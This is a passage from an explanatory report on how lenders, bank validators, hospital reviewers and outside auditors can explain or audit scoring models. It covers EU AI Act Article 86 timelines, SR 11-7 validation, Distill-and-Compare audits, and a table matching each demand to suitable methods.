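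This wording seems to leave more room for approximation than the Court's "actually applied". An account of the main elements doesn't have to be complete, so a local explanation that correctly identifies the few most important factors could be enough. The district mimic would still fail, because a factor that played no part in the decision can't be one of its main elements.

Article 86 also entitles the applicant to know what role the score played in the decision, which no explanation method provides. A SHAP chart describes only the score. An officer who barely looked at the score and refused her because of a phone call to her employer would have to say so. The lender therefore needs a record of how its staff reached the decision as well as an explanation of the model.

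It is unclear when anyone can use this right. Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) told consumers that Article 86 would apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) amended the Act and postponed the main rules on high-risk systems, but not Article 86, so the right has formally applied since August.

However, Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems. The postponed provisions include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, which now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). A lender could argue that it has no high-risk system until then, though an applicant could reply that Annex III already lists credit scoring. The applicant's case is stronger under the GDPR if the decision was fully automated.

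For a system on the market before the high-risk rules start, the Act applies to operators only if the system's design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but a private bank that doesn't change its model's design might never have to give an applicant an explanation under Article 86. That could depend on whether retraining a model on new data counts as a significant change in design.

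### What a bank's validators need

A bank's validators can usually examine the whole model, and they have to decide whether it is fit to use at all. In the United States, their work has followed guidance issued in 2011 by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, known as SR 11-7 and OCC 11-12. Sudjianto and Zhang, writing in October 2024, divide validation under this guidance into three parts:

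- Conceptual soundness: whether the data, assumptions and design suit the purpose, and whether the model is interpretable.
- Outcome analysis: how reliable the predictions are, where the model is weak, and how it copes with noisy inputs.
- Ongoing monitoring: whether applicants, or the relationship between their features and default, have changed since the bank built the model.

They recommend more thorough validation for riskier models. Developers can do some of the testing, but independent reviewers should examine their work critically.

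Validators need an explanation of a model to judge its conceptual soundness, but not for outcome analysis and monitoring, which mostly compare predictions with results. For example, Sudjianto and Zhang favour features that push the outcome in one direction, such as income, where a higher figure generally means a better credit score. A validator would want to know whether the model's predictions follow that pattern for everyone.

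Queries alone can't rule out that a large model reverses a feature's direction for some applicant. Testing every combination of 20 features at ten values each would take 10²⁰ runs, so the validator could test only a sample. An additive mimic can point to a suspicious feature, as it did on the FICO data, but it can't rule out a reversal for every applicant. For a ReLU network, the validator needs the sign of the feature's coefficient in every region to do that. For a directly readable additive model with no pair terms, the validator only needs to look at the feature's curve.

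Sudjianto and Zhang also warn that a correct model can cause losses if a bank uses it in conditions it wasn't designed for. Exact regions also let a validator count how many of this month's applicants fall into regions that contained few or no training rows, and treat a rising number as a warning. A mimic is a poor substitute because it may not match the model for these applicants.

Validators can therefore use approximations to decide what to investigate. They have no good reason to approve a model based on an approximation, since they can test the model itself.

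### What a hospital's safety reviewers need

In Europe, a hospital that buys a model can't yet rely on the AI Act to make the vendor more open. According to *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a summary by the law firm Goodwin, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. They apply from December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III, including those for emergency triage.

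A manufacturer that has lawfully sold even one unit of a device before the starting date can also keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. A hospital could therefore buy a new device in 2029 whose AI never had to meet them. Patients can't rely on Article 86 for such a device unless the system is also in Annex III. The European Commission has until 1 August 2027 to publish guidelines on how the Act fits with existing product law.

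For now, a hospital that wants to test a vendor's model may have to ask for query access in the contract. Reviewers should first compare the model's predictions with outcomes for the hospital's own patients, which they can do without an explanation of the model. They should then check whether the model depends on anything without medical meaning, such as the type of x-ray machine, which one network picked up on.

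If a hospital suspects that a risk score depends on the ward code, it can change only that code in a few hundred patient records and run the model again.

Local explanations can help reviewers identify possible problems, but reading a few of them can't rule out that a model misuses a feature for only a small group of patients. Changing that feature in every available record would be much more likely to reveal the misuse. The experiments with decision-makers also suggest that it isn't enough for clinicians to like the explanations.

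### Auditing a score from outside

An outside auditor may have neither a model's weights nor permission to query it. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) proposes a method for this situation that uses a file containing some features of each person, the score the company gave them, and what later happened. The auditor trains a readable mimic model on the scores and another readable model on the true outcomes. Differences between the two models suggest where the company's scores treat people in ways the outcomes would not justify. The paper demonstrates the method on COMPAS, loans from the online lender Lending Club, and two sets of police data.

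Suppose the loan network's score is meant to be the log-odds of default. In a trial, the lender approved everyone and recorded who defaulted, with equal numbers of people at each of four points:

| d | m | Network's score | Share who defaulted | The same share in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 18% | −1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 27% | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 62% | 0.5 |

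The additive mimic of the scores is −1.5 + d + m, as before, while an additive model of the outcomes is −1.5 + 1.5d + 0.5m. This suggests that the lender gives missed payments twice as much weight as the default data support, and debt too little.

On average, the network gives missed payments too much weight, but for applicants without debt it gives them too little. For these applicants, missed payments add 0.5 to the log-odds of default but nothing to the network's score. The additive mimic can't show this difference.

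The second model makes the audit more informative than a mimic alone. Suppose the auditor's file contains the district code r instead of missed payments m, and r equals m in every record. The mimic gives r a weight of 1, which looks like discrimination by district. But the outcome model gives it a weight of 0.5, because people in districts with a high r default more often. The auditor can conclude that the score is harsher on these districts than their defaults justify, but cannot conclude that the lender uses the code.

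Real outcome records are also less complete than those in the trial. A lender would normally refuse everyone at (1, 1), so their repayment rate would be unknown. The outcome model would have to estimate it from the other three groups, and nothing in the file could show that the estimate was wrong. In criminal justice, the recorded outcome is usually rearrest, which is not the same as reoffending.

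Tan and colleagues also devised a statistical test for whether the file lacks an important feature that the company used. One simple way to look for such a gap is to compare the two models' errors. If the file contained debt but not missed payments, the models would have to treat everyone with d = 1 alike, predicting a score of 0 and a default rate of 56 per cent. People with m = 1 would then have higher scores and default more often than predicted, while people with m = 0 would be lower on both. Errors that match in this way suggest that the score reflects something missing from the file. But this simple check would miss a feature that affects the score and has no connection with default, which may be what an auditor is looking for.

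The team tested ProPublica's data and found that they probably lack one or more key features that COMPAS uses. This is plausible because the public records leave out many of the questionnaire's answers. The gap also limits what we can learn from any mimic built from those records, including the regression at the centre of the ProPublica dispute.

A defendant usually has a narrower question, such as whether a mistyped entry raised the score. An agency that uses COMPAS can answer this exactly by correcting the entry and recalculating the score. A mimic model built from public records can't be relied on to answer it, because those records may not include the entry.

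### Matching methods to demands

The table below leaves out hidden-neuron analysis because none of these demands concerns a single neuron. The method is more useful to engineers who want to repair or edit a network.

| Demand | Methods that can meet it | Access required | Check to run first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refused US applicant wants the specific principal reasons | A readable model; SHAP with a fixed reference group; direct tests of each factor | The ability to run the model on altered applications | Replace each factor with its reference value and see which changes lower the score most |
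| A refused EU applicant wants to know how an automated decision was made | Counterfactuals, with a list of the data used | Queries; an authority or court can also see trade secrets | Run the altered application and confirm that the decision changes |
| A person affected by a decision that staff made with a high-risk system wants its main elements (Article 86) | A local explanation or counterfactual, with an account of what staff did | Queries and a record of the decision | Confirm that Article 86 already covers the system, then that each named factor affects the score |
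| A bank's validators want to know whether the model is sound | A readable model; a full list of regions for a ReLU network; an additive mimic to find suspicious features | Full access to the model and training data | Test whether key features ever push the score in the wrong direction |
| A hospital's reviewers want to find dependence on irrelevant features | Direct tests; local explanations to suggest what to test | Queries and the hospital's own patient records | Compare predictions with outcomes for the hospital's own patients |
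| An outside auditor wants to know whether a secret score treats groups fairly | Distill-and-Compare | Features, scores and outcomes for the same people; no queries | Test whether the file lacks features that the score uses |
| A defendant wants to know whether a wrong entry changed a risk score | Recalculation with the correct entry; a published scorecard | One run of the scoring system, or its formula | Compare every entry with the original records |
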